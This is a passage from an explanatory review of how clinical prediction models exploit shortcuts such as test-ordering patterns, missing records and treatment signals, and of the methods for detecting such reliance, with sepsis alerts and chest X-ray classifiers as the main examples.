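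For 233 of the 272 tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with survival, whatever the result. Tested patients were usually more likely to die, but for 22 tests, including some typical of routine check-ups, they were more likely to live. For 118 of 174 tests (68%), the test's timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind) predicted survival more accurately than its result.

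White blood cell counts, which can rise with infection and fall with bone marrow failure, show how the timing of a test can predict survival. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order blood tests at night unless they think the patient is ill. Survival was lower still, at 78.9%, among patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous one. When at least a year had passed since the previous count, 97.4% of patients with a low count survived.

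Early-morning tests come mostly from patients already staying in hospital, which explained part of the link between the hour of a test and survival, but not all of it. The study also used deliberately simple models, each given one type of test plus the patient's age, sex and race, so it doesn't show that timing would predict survival better than the test results in a model with access to the whole record. It shows a strong correlation in the data, which a model may or may not rely on.

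Sharafoddini and colleagues trained a simple model only on which of 36 tests each patient was missing. It predicted death within 30 days of discharge with an AUC of 0.68. The model had no test results, so all its information about the patients came from their clinicians' choices about which tests to order.

### Which records a patient has

Whole sources of data can be missing too. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi-2M in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. It is the type of model behind chatbots, trained on sequences of diagnoses instead of words. They built it from the records of 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Its average AUC on held-out volunteers was about 0.76.

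UK Biobank combines volunteers' own reports with records from family doctors, hospitals, and cancer and death registries, but not every source is available for every person and period. Hospitals account for 93% of diagnoses of septicaemia, an infection of the bloodstream. The model predicted a rate of septicaemia eight times as high in people with any other hospital data as in people with none. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the predicted rate was on average ten times as high.

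Some of this difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker than others. But if UK Biobank has no hospital records for a volunteer, septicaemia will rarely appear in that person's history, whether or not they had it, and the model learns that people without hospital records seldom get it. Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of the associations are artefacts of how UK Biobank put its data together. The eightfold figure doesn't measure how much of the difference is an artefact, because it compares different people, not the same person with and without a hospital record.

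The team also applied the model, without retraining, to 1.93 million people in Danish registries. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar forward-looking test in UK Biobank. The Danish data had no information on smoking, alcohol or body weight, which alone could explain the drop. So the model's ranking of patients held up well in a country with a different system of records. However, AUC measures only ranking. The Danish histories came from a hospital register, so everyone with a diagnosis had hospital data. If this made the model predict a rate of septicaemia several times too high for everyone, the ranking and the AUC would not change.

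### The same test at two hospitals

Suppose hospitals A and B each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors at Hospital A order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, while Hospital B tests everyone on arrival.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, lactate ordered | 90 | 90 | 180 | 50% |
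| Hospital A, no lactate ordered | 10 | 810 | 820 | 1.2% |
| Hospital B, lactate ordered | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

A model trained at Hospital A using only whether a lactate test was ordered would assign a 50% risk of sepsis to patients with an order and 1.2% to those without. Its AUC there would be 0.90. At Hospital B, where every patient has an order, it would assign everyone a 50% risk and so predict 500 cases of sepsis when there were 100. Its AUC would be 0.5. The model would fail at Hospital B because the two hospitals order the test for different reasons. Their patients are equally ill, and their laboratories may be equally good.

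The error can also go the other way. If a small hospital can't measure lactate at night, its night-time patients will have no result, and the model will give each of them a risk of 1.2%, as if a doctor had examined them and found nothing worrying.

The same problem can arise at Hospital A even if the model stays there. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, describes a "curse of knowing". Once doctors know that a measurement affects the prediction, they may change their reasons for taking it, and it then no longer means what it meant in the training data. Suppose doctors at Hospital A learn that a lactate order raises the sepsis score, and start ordering the test for anyone they want watched more closely. They now test 95 of the 100 patients with sepsis and 380 of the other 900. Only 20% of the patients tested now have sepsis, but the model still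 puts their risk at 50%.

Groenwold expects this to happen more with a printed score chart, which shows doctors exactly what counts towards the score, than with a model that runs unseen inside the record system. This is an odd argument for not telling doctors what a model uses, but it follows from the mechanism.

Groenwold illustrated the problem with 20,000 simulated patients who had two risk factors. Doctors could measure one of them, but the other never entered the record. Patients with high values of both were more likely to become ill and more likely to have the first factor measured. About half the patients had no measurement. Groenwold trained one model with a missing indicator and another with multiple imputation, then applied both to new patients under different testing habits.

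| Who has the measurement when the model is in use | AUC with missing indicator | AUC with multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Same habits as in training | 0.699 | 0.622 |
| Everyone | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| A random half | 0.541 | 0.663 |

As long as testing habits stayed the same, the missing indicator was clearly better. It even beat a reference model trained and tested with no missing measurements, which scored 0.663, because the doctors' decision to measure contained information about the unrecorded risk factor. The model with the indicator overestimated risk by about 10 percentage points on average when everyone had the measurement, as at Hospital B, and did little better than chance when a random half had it.

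The figures for multiple imputation are probably too good, because Groenwold apparently used the outcome to help fill in missing values, even for the new patients. Nobody knows the outcome when making a real prediction. This problem doesn't affect the fall in the other column.

### The case for using these signals

Sisk and colleagues argue that developers should treat measurement patterns as an opportunity as well as a nuisance. Selective testing can bias a study of what causes a disease, but a prediction only has to be accurate. A doctor's decision to order a test is evidence about the patient, often based on things that no one recorded. When Sharafoddini and colleagues supplemented the test results with indicators of which tests were missing, the AUC rose by up to 0.04, so the gaps contained some information that the results did not.

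Including the indicator also has a practical advantage. A model without it may still detect missing tests from filler values or from the way a decision tree handles gaps, whereas a developer who includes it can at least check how much weight it gets.

Indicators for missing data don't always help, however. Ehrig and colleagues simulated records of older patients at risk of falls and found that these indicators neither improved nor worsened predictions, even when the simulated risk of falling depended on them. They also worry about models that repeat a suspicion the clinician already has. Such a model could still help a manager plan intensive care beds, but a doctor who ordered a lactate test gains nothing from an alert based on that order.

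Sisk and colleagues qualify their recommendation by warning that these models may not carry over to places with different testing protocols, as in the lactate example. The models are probably safest at the hospital that supplied the training data, for a task that comes after the testing decisions, with regular checks that testing habits haven't changed.

*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, November 2026) estimated how much of a newer model's performance could come from testing patterns. The researchers trained a transformer on 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients with myeloma or ovarian cancer. It predicted which of 162 complications would newly appear in a patient's record within two years. The researchers filled in every missing test result beforehand, so the model couldn't detect which tests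 doctors had ordered on a given day. It could still use the number of days with tests and the spacing between them.

A separate model given only test counts and the time they spanned reached an average AUC of 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full model. Its improvement over chance (0.5) was nearly two thirds of the full model's. The full model may have relied on counts less than this suggests, because the laboratory values could supply much of the same information. To test this, the team shuffled which test was which, leaving the number and spacing of test days unchanged, and the full model's AUC fell to 0.57. A model that relied mainly on the amount of testing should have scored higher. But shuffling also produced inputs unlike any in the training data, such as a sodium level in place of a platelet count, and these could have disrupted the model's use of the counts as well.

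The team also checked whether the tests were part of the investigation that led to the diagnosis. When they excluded complications recorded within 90 days of the tests, the AUC for death barely changed. The AUC for bacterial infections fell by 0.062, partly because the exclusion removed patients with repeated infections. The model evidently did not depend only on investigations already under way.

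### Sepsis alerts and the moment of suspicion

Sepsis alerts are among the most widely used predictive models in hospitals. They are most useful before doctors suspect sepsis, because early antibiotics save lives. But once doctors suspect it, they order blood cultures, lactate tests and antibiotics, and these orders enter the record that the model uses.

Epic Systems, an American supplier of health record software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. Like a chest drain on an X-ray, an antibiotic order reflects treatment a clinician has already chosen.

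In a 2021 outside test of that version, Wong, Otles and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures come from a summary in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

The 2021 result was poor, and even that may have overstated the model's accuracy. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined how models perform when researchers count only the scores from before treatment begins. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUC of the first version of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47 in that study, slightly worse than chance. Tjandra explained in Smith's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that data from after a doctor first suspects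 sepsis can make a model look strong without making it more useful to doctors.

The drop doesn't prove that the model relied on treatment. Scores from before treatment also come from earlier in the illness, when the patient's temperature and blood pressure may still be close to normal, so a model that used only clinical signs would also be less accurate. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to delete the antibiotic orders from patients' records and score the records again. The answer matters less to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model, because a model that can't identify patients before their doctors do doesn't provide an early warning.

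Most evaluations stop counting scores at the "onset" of sepsis, but doctors may be concerned well before then. The usual research definition, Sepsis-3, requires signs of failing organs as well as a suspected infection, which is identified by a clinician's orders for cultures and antibiotics. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case summary than on a busy ward. Even so, an alert three hours before the Sepsis-3 onset would count as early in the evaluation but could be hours late in practice.

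#### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four large American health systems. Dutta and colleagues tested it on 198,494 visits in a Massachusetts hospital network, where it ran without clinicians seeing its scores.

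| Evaluation | Version | AUC with the usual scoring | AUC with only scores from before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 (before treatment) |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.90 (before the first culture, lactate or antibiotic order) |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 0.89 | 0.75 (before the first lactate order) |

The small fall in Wong and colleagues' study is a good sign for the new version. When it flagged a patient with sepsis, it did so a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order, depending on the health system. The original version did worse in the same comparison.

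Dutta and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. They found that performance on Sepsis-3 did not fall when they ended the evaluation at the first blood culture or antibiotic order. But their Sepsis-3 evaluation already ended at a culture or antibiotics, so the extra restriction excluded little more. Performance fell slightly under another definition, SEP-1, whose cutoff depends on measures such as vital signs and organ failure.

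Stopping at the first lactate order reduced performance much more, from 0.89 to 0.75. The new version handles most missing values without imputation, so it could in principle learn from the absence of a lactate result, like the model at Hospital A. The researchers conclude that performance did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the fall to 0.75.

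The AUC may instead have fallen because the analysis kept mainly patients who had a lactate order at some point. These patients are harder to tell apart because most of them look ill. As the AUC fell, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, and that measure tends to rise when the disease is more common in the group. The AUC was also 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, even with the usual scoring. Wong and colleagues kept patients without any lactate order in their comparison, and stopping at the first order lowered their AUCs by at most 0.02. Their result is the better guide to how much the model gains from clinicians' orders.

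It doesn't settle the question, because suspicion can enter the record before anyone orders a test. A worried nurse checks a patient more often, and Agniel and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients whose nurses recorded vital signs more often were more likely to have a cardiac arrest. Epic's second version uses nursing assessments as inputs, so it may still be picking up some of this concern. The alerts in Wong and colleagues' study were also live, so they could have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that define a case of sepsis. But the researchers found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

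The new version is also unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and Epic advises hospitals to ignore those scores. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

#### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

The evaluations above mostly assess a model once per hospital visit, using its highest score before sepsis or discharge. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared this method with hourly assessment, using 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area and a version of Epic's second model without local retraining. The model had an AUC of 0.86 when assessed once per visit, but averaged 0.62 when assessed every hour on predicting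 sepsis within the next eight hours.

The decision to discharge healthier patients can improve a model's apparent performance by reducing the number of scores they receive. Tuttle and colleagues' per-visit scoring represented each patient with sepsis by their highest score in the eight hours before onset, a period that can include 32 scores. It represented each patient without sepsis by their highest score of the whole stay, but half of these patients left within 4.7 hours, after about 19 scores. Even if the scores varied at random, the highest of 32 would tend to exceed the highest of 19.

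The hourly method also compares patients at the same point in their stay. Most sepsis in this study began within 12 hours of arrival, and the model gave its highest scores early on. An evaluation that pools scores from all hours gives a model some credit just for scoring new arrivals higher. This may partly explain why Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours of a score, although their local retraining probably helped too. There were about 6 false alerts for every true one in the per-visit analysis and 24 in the hourly analysis, a large difference for the staff who receive them.

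Developers have also begun to use large language models to extract information from doctors' and nurses' notes for sepsis prediction. Dutta and colleagues expect this to improve performance and mention "the suspicion of infection" as something such a model could extract. It would probably improve the AUC, but it would also give the model the clinician's suspicion directly rather than through a lactate order. That would make it even more important to evaluate the model on predictions made before the clinician suspected infection.

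### When treatment hides the risk

The concern with the sepsis alerts was that a record of treatment would raise a patient's predicted risk. Effective treatment can also make a dangerous condition look safe if the model's inputs don't include the treatment.

The best-known case comes from a 1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015). Researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the models, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients.

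Suppose 15% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care, but doctors send them to intensive care, where only 5% die. Among other pneumonia patients, 10% die. A model trained on these records predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma, which is correct as long as doctors keep treating them as before. If the hospital uses the model to decide who can go home, patients with asthma will be among the first to leave, and their risk will rise to 15% or more.

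An ordinary held-out test would not reveal the problem, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care. A test at another hospital would probably not reveal it either, since doctors there are just as likely to treat asthma as an emergency. The researchers noticed it only because one of their models produced rules they could read. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but they decided against using it on patients because it might have learned the same thing about asthma, and they could not tell what else it had learned.

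## How can one test what a diagnostic model relies on?

The most direct test of whether a model relies on a cue is to change only that cue and see whether the model's output changes, as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did when they swapped the laterality markers on COVID-19 films. Researchers must first suspect the cue, and they must be able to change it without disturbing the rest of the input. That is easy in health records, where an antibiotic order is a separate entry that a researcher can delete, but harder in an image, where a scanner's noise may cover every pixel. Most methods are therefore less direct. Some identify likely shortcuts before anyone trains a model, and others look for signs of reliance in a trained model.

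### Auditing the data before training

A model can learn a shortcut only if the cue predicts the label and the model can recognise the cue in its input. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) measure these two conditions separately and call them utility and detectability. Their procedure, G-AUDIT, comes from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and extends the approach of *Data AUDIT* (2023) from images to text and health records. It checks every attribute the dataset records about its cases, such as the patient's age or the year the photograph was taken.

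Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the earlier table of 1,000 chest X-rays, the uncertainty about whether a patient has a pneumothorax is 0.72 bits. Knowing whether the X-ray shows a drain reduces it by 48%, to 0.37 bits. The drain would therefore score about 0.48 on a scale where an attribute identical to the label scores 1.

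To measure detectability, the researchers train a separate network to predict the attribute from the input, and calculate how much its predictions reveal about the true values. If older patients have more melanomas, though, this network could predict age partly by recognising melanoma. The researchers therefore train one network on malignant images and another on benign ones, so that the diagnosis can't help with the prediction.

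Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with labels reduced to malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

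The height of the original image was still detectable after the team had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions. Height is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic. Age was almost as useful as height for predicting malignancy but much harder to detect from the picture. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but did not help predict malignancy in this collection.

To find out how much a utility as small as 0.05 could matter in practice, the researchers planted an artificial mark with a similar utility, trained a network on the marked images and tested it on images where the link between mark and diagnosis was reversed. The AUC was about 0.2 lower than on images where the link held. This is close to a worst case, since the mark was perfectly detectable and a link rarely reverses completely.

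The team also audited the intensive care records of 34,386 patients, for a model that predicts death. Missing values were among the most detectable attributes, partly because the dataset represented a missing temperature by a negative number. But the use of a ventilator and of drugs that raise blood pressure, both care-process signals, was also highly detectable.

This kind of audit measures a risk in the data, so it can be done before any diagnostic model exists. A genuine sign of disease will also score high on both measures, so an expert still has to decide which attributes are legitimate. The audit can also only test attributes that the dataset records. Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure would have detected watermarks and chest drains automatically, but that is only true if someone has noted which images contain them. Few datasets record pen marks, for example, though the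 Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a skin model that gave 40% more false positives when clinicians had marked the skin.

### Training a detector for one suspected shortcut

The contrast and sharpness of an X-ray vary with the machine and its settings, but nobody records them. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect these differences. They randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves, altered the contrast of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Because the X-rays were all normal and the split was random, the network could only learn the difference in contrast. They did the same for sharpness.

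The researchers run these networks, which they call "shortcut detectives", on a COVID-19 dataset without further training. If a network can separate the positive films from the negative ones, the two groups differ in contrast or sharpness, and a diagnostic model could use that difference.

The researchers first tested each shortcut detector on films from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group, where the positive and negative films came from the same hospitals and months. To pass, a detector had to score an AUC near 0.5 on the original films and near 1 after the researchers added the shortcut to the positive ones. All the detectors passed, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.56 before the shortcut was added and 1.00 after. The researchers then ran them on four other collections.

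| Collection | AUC of the sharpness detective | AUC of the contrast detective |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx (public, compiled by computer scientists) | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Valencia region, Spain | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC (public, many American institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Zhang and colleagues also trained two COVID-19 classifiers. The one trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on COVIDx test films but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. The one trained on the Henry Ford films had an AUC of 0.78 on Henry Ford test films and 0.75 to 0.79 on the other collections. A developer who tested each classifier only on films from its own collection would have chosen the COVIDx one, which did worse on films from other collections.

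Each test can detect only the shortcut it was designed to find. The Valencia collection passed both tests, but DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's networks, trained on films from the same region, did badly on films from elsewhere, though the two teams may not have used the same films. The COVIDx result also doesn't prove that the classifier trained on that dataset relied on contrast or sharpness, because the dataset's positive and negative films could also have differed in other ways.

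### Comparing patients with and without the cue

Researchers can compare a trained model's performance on images with and without a cue, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did with chest drains. A difference in performance doesn't prove that the model relies on the cue, because one group may be harder to diagnose for another reason, such as having more small collapsed lungs.

One test is to compare two models on the same group of patients. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, trained a network to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on 10,000 chest X-rays. All but 50 of the X-rays came from women with an effusion or men without one. The researchers trained a second network on X-rays balanced by sex.

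On a balanced test set, the first network averaged about 66% accuracy, but only 26% in the worst of the four groups (men and women, with and without effusion), well below chance. The second network did much better in its worst group. Both networks were tested on the same films, so the difficulty of the films can't explain the difference.

This comparison requires a label for the cue and enough data to train a balanced model. A hospital that bought a finished product usually can't retrain it, but it can still build a matched test set, as Badgeley and colleagues did for hip fractures.

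### Hiding the diseased part of the image

Researchers who don't know which cue a model relies on can instead hide the disease. If the model still gets the diagnosis right, it must be using something else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mask of Truth* with 93,203 chest X-rays and five conditions. They made versions with the lungs blacked out, either along their outline or with a rectangle that also hid their shape, and versions that showed only the lungs.

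Networks trained and tested on X-rays with the lungs hidden behind a rectangle still reached an AUC of at least 0.74, with the lowest score for pneumonia. A model that used only the patient's year of birth, sex and the X-ray view reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so the masked X-rays contained useful information beyond those three facts. A radiology resident with five years' experience also read a sample of the X-rays, and found two of the 35 cases among those with the lungs hidden. One of the two was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the lungs are hidden.

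These results show that the rest of the film contains information about the diagnosis, but not that an ordinary network uses it, because these networks were trained only on films with the lungs hidden. Sourget and colleagues therefore also took the networks trained on whole films and tested them on the masked ones. For all five conditions, these networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. For three of the conditions, they performed near or below chance when only the lungs were visible.

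That result is closer to evidence of reliance, but it has two other possible explanations. A film with its middle blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to it unpredictably. The area outside the lungs also contains some clinical evidence, including the heart and effusions, which collect around the lungs' edges. The researchers tested the second explanation by gradually enlarging the mask. For most conditions, the largest drop in AUC came only when the mask covered most of the film, by which point it should also have hidden the heart and the edges of the lungs.

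Hiding the diseased region can also make a biased model look sound, because masking can't reveal a shortcut inside that region. The same team studied glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.58 or 0.44 with the disc hidden, depending on the mask, and 0.78 with only the disc visible, as one would expect from a sound model. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only one of the two groups, healthy or ill, the AUC rose to 1.0. The network's output evidently depended on how large the disc appeared, and size alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

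### What saliency maps can and cannot show

A saliency map is a heatmap showing how much each part of an image influences the model's output, like those in Yi's study of labels on bone X-rays. The simplest method calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Other methods cover one patch of the image at a time and measure the effect. Saliency maps are popular because they require only a model and an image, without a list of suspected artefacts.

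These maps sometimes work as intended. In Sourget and colleagues' study, maps for an enlarged heart highlighted pacemakers, which are common in heart patients but don't enlarge the heart. But on films without lungs, the maps highlighted areas at the edge of the film for no visible reason. For glaucoma, they highlighted the optic disc, which is the right place. However, a map can't show whether the network used the disc's size or its structure.

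Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the maps on networks whose faults they knew. For one task, estimating bone age from hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty and then trained a network. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the tag to other images made it classify more than 85% of them as pre-pubertal, and as sound only if that figure was below 10%. They repeated the experiment with a striped pattern and with a slight blur in the background, and on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

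When the tag was in the image, maps from the faulty network highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. But maps from the sound network, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A user would therefore see a highlighted tag in both cases and might reject the sound network. With the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even for someone who knew what to look for.

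Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For a faulty classifier, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw an explanation, whether a saliency map or one of two other kinds. So explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier.

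Telling participants about the possible cues in advance helped with only one method, which measures how much the output depends on a concept the user has named, such as "hospital tag". The median for that method fell to 2. The method is of little use against an unknown cue, because the user has to name the cue first.

Radiologists might do better with X-rays than the participants did with dog breeds. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as revealing a cue. In Adebayo and colleagues' data, three of the four mapping methods gave quite different maps for faulty and sound networks, even on hand X-rays without a tag. A statistical comparison could detect that difference, but someone with a single model and a few maps has nothing to compare them with. For that person,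 a map is more useful for checking a suspected cue than for finding an unknown one, and if it highlights an object, they could edit that object in the image to test whether the model relies on it.

### Comparing maps across a whole dataset

Achara and colleagues built a statistical comparison called OSCAR, which uses three networks: the one under examination, one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and one trained to recognise an attribute such as sex. They divide each test image into a grid, rank the squares by their importance to each network, and take each square's median rank across all the images. They then calculate a partial correlation, which measures how closely the first network's ranking resembles the attribute network's after removing what the balanced network's ranking explains.

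For the effusion network trained with only 50 exceptions, this correlation was about 0.9. It fell towards zero as the researchers raised the share of exceptions in the training data to 40%. A second type of network showed lower correlations but a similar decline. OSCAR doesn't require anyone to know what the cue looks like. This is an advantage over looking at maps one by one, because sex or race may leave traces that people can't see. However, the user has to know which attribute to suspect and have it recorded for every patient.

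The method also has the same faults as the maps it uses. Two networks may use the same region for different reasons, as in the example of the optic disc. Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR more strictly by weakening the influence of the squares it had linked to the attribute. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces and the attribute was gender, accuracy in the worst group rose from 21% to 75%. On the chest X-rays it rose only from 26% to 30%, and for the second type of network it fell slightly. The researchers suspect that the traces of sex are spread across the whole chest, but the map may instead have identified the wrong squares.

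### Generating altered images for doctors to judge

A counterfactual edit avoids some of these problems because it shows what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used a generative model to make such edits for five AI classifiers that distinguish melanoma from similar-looking lesions. The generative model altered real images to produce versions that a classifier scored as more or less likely to be malignant. Dermatologists then compared the versions and described the differences in medical terms.

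The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. They also relied on features that dermatologists would not want them to use, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. This is the only one of these methods that both finds cues without anyone having to guess them beforehand and has people with medical training decide which are legitimate.

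Such a result still falls short of a clean test of reliance for two reasons. First, a generated image usually differs from the original in several ways at once. If the pigment is darker and the colours are warmer, one has to edit each separately to learn which of them changed the score. Second, generated images may contain differences that doctors cannot see and therefore cannot describe. Zhang and colleagues ran their contrast detective on a mixture of real chest X-rays and convincing synthetic ones, and it separated them almost perfectly. The same doubt applies to *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, which generated retinal images with signs of disease added or removed. Experts judged these images realistic, but the images could still contain something new that affects a network.

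Simpler edits, such as exchanging one patient's image for another's or erasing a lesion, also work on vision-language models.

### Age, sex and race: encoded or relied on?

Patient characteristics are the hardest cues to test because nobody can erase a patient's age from an X-ray, yet networks are good at recognising them. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) reported in *Reading Race* that networks can identify a patient's race from medical images, which human experts can't do. (The published version of 2022 is usually cited under its first author, Judy Gichoya.) Researchers still largely can't explain how the networks do it. In a later study of how networks recognise demographic attributes, listed by Stanford, the signals that researchers could identify accounted for about 15% of the networks' performance in radiology and 42% in dermatology.

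A diagnostic model that can recognise a patient's race does not necessarily use it to make a diagnosis. A simple classifier could read the patient's sex about equally well from the internal representations of Achara and colleagues' two effusion networks (AUC 0.92 for the biased network and 0.91 for the balanced one), yet only the biased network failed badly in its worst group. The same limit applies to toolkits that search for shortcuts in a network's internal representation, such as the one presented in *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026), because the representation alone shows only what the network's final step could use.

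Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a test that goes further. They began with networks that detect effusions on chest X-rays and had never received the patient's age. The networks still encoded age, though weakly, since the researchers could estimate it from the internal representation with an average error of 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everyone gives an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained specifically to predict age had an error of 6.4 years.

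The team then varied how strongly the network encoded age. They gave it a second output that predicted age, and trained the shared part of the network either to help or to hinder that prediction. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, which produced 125 networks that encoded age to different degrees. They measured each network's unfairness by how much its sensitivity and false-alarm rate changed with the patient's age. Unfairness should increase with the strength of the encoding if the networks use age as a shortcut, and should show no systematic change if the encoding is incidental.

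In the original data, patients with an effusion were on average only about three years older than those without. Networks that encoded age more weakly were slightly less unfair (the correlation between the error in predicting age and the unfairness was −0.22). This correlation strengthened to −0.67 when the researchers removed some cases to widen the age gap to 11 years, and it disappeared when they balanced the ages. Among networks that encoded age about equally strongly, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of life after balanced training and by 47% after skewed training, so measuring the encoding alone would not have distinguished these networks.

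Brown and colleagues also tested race in networks that detect an enlarged heart. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair. Encoding was measured this time by the accuracy of race prediction, so its positive correlation with unfairness (0.47) indicates a shortcut. Some of the networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, which suggests that the information about race wasn't useful.

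For acne, by contrast, changing how strongly the networks encoded age had no statistically significant effect on the unfairness. Other evidence had seemed to suggest a shortcut: patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other skin conditions, the networks encoded age strongly, and their performance varied by up to 53% per decade of age. The researchers suggest other causes of the unfairness, for example that a condition may look different in different groups or that the labels may be less accurate for some groups.

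I would not lean heavily on that contrast.

The correlation for acne (−0.18) narrowly missed statistical significance, and the one for effusions in the original data (−0.22) narrowly reached it. The results for the skewed data and for race are much clearer. The test also shows only whether unfairness depends on the encoding, not how much harm the shortcut does.

Unequal performance across demographic groups does not prove that a model relies on artefacts. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reported systematic demographic biases in a leading vision-language model across five datasets. Such biases matter to patients whatever their cause, but finding the cause takes a further test.

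### When a patient characteristic is legitimate evidence

Breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a model that did not use these facts would be less accurate. Brown and colleagues accept the use of a characteristic if it correlates with the risk or appearance of the disease among the patients on whom the model will be used. They count its use as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without making it considerably more accurate. They treat race as a social construct and think any use of it is likely to be a shortcut.

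Even a correct prior can lead a model to miss disease in lower-risk patients. Suppose a disease affects 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones, and a film shows a sign that is ten times as common in patients with the disease as in those without. For an older patient, the sign raises the odds of disease from 0.25 to 2.5, a probability of 71%. For a younger patient, it raises them from 0.053 to 0.53, a probability of 34%. A model that raises an alert at 50% will flag the older patient but not the younger one, although both probabilities are correct.

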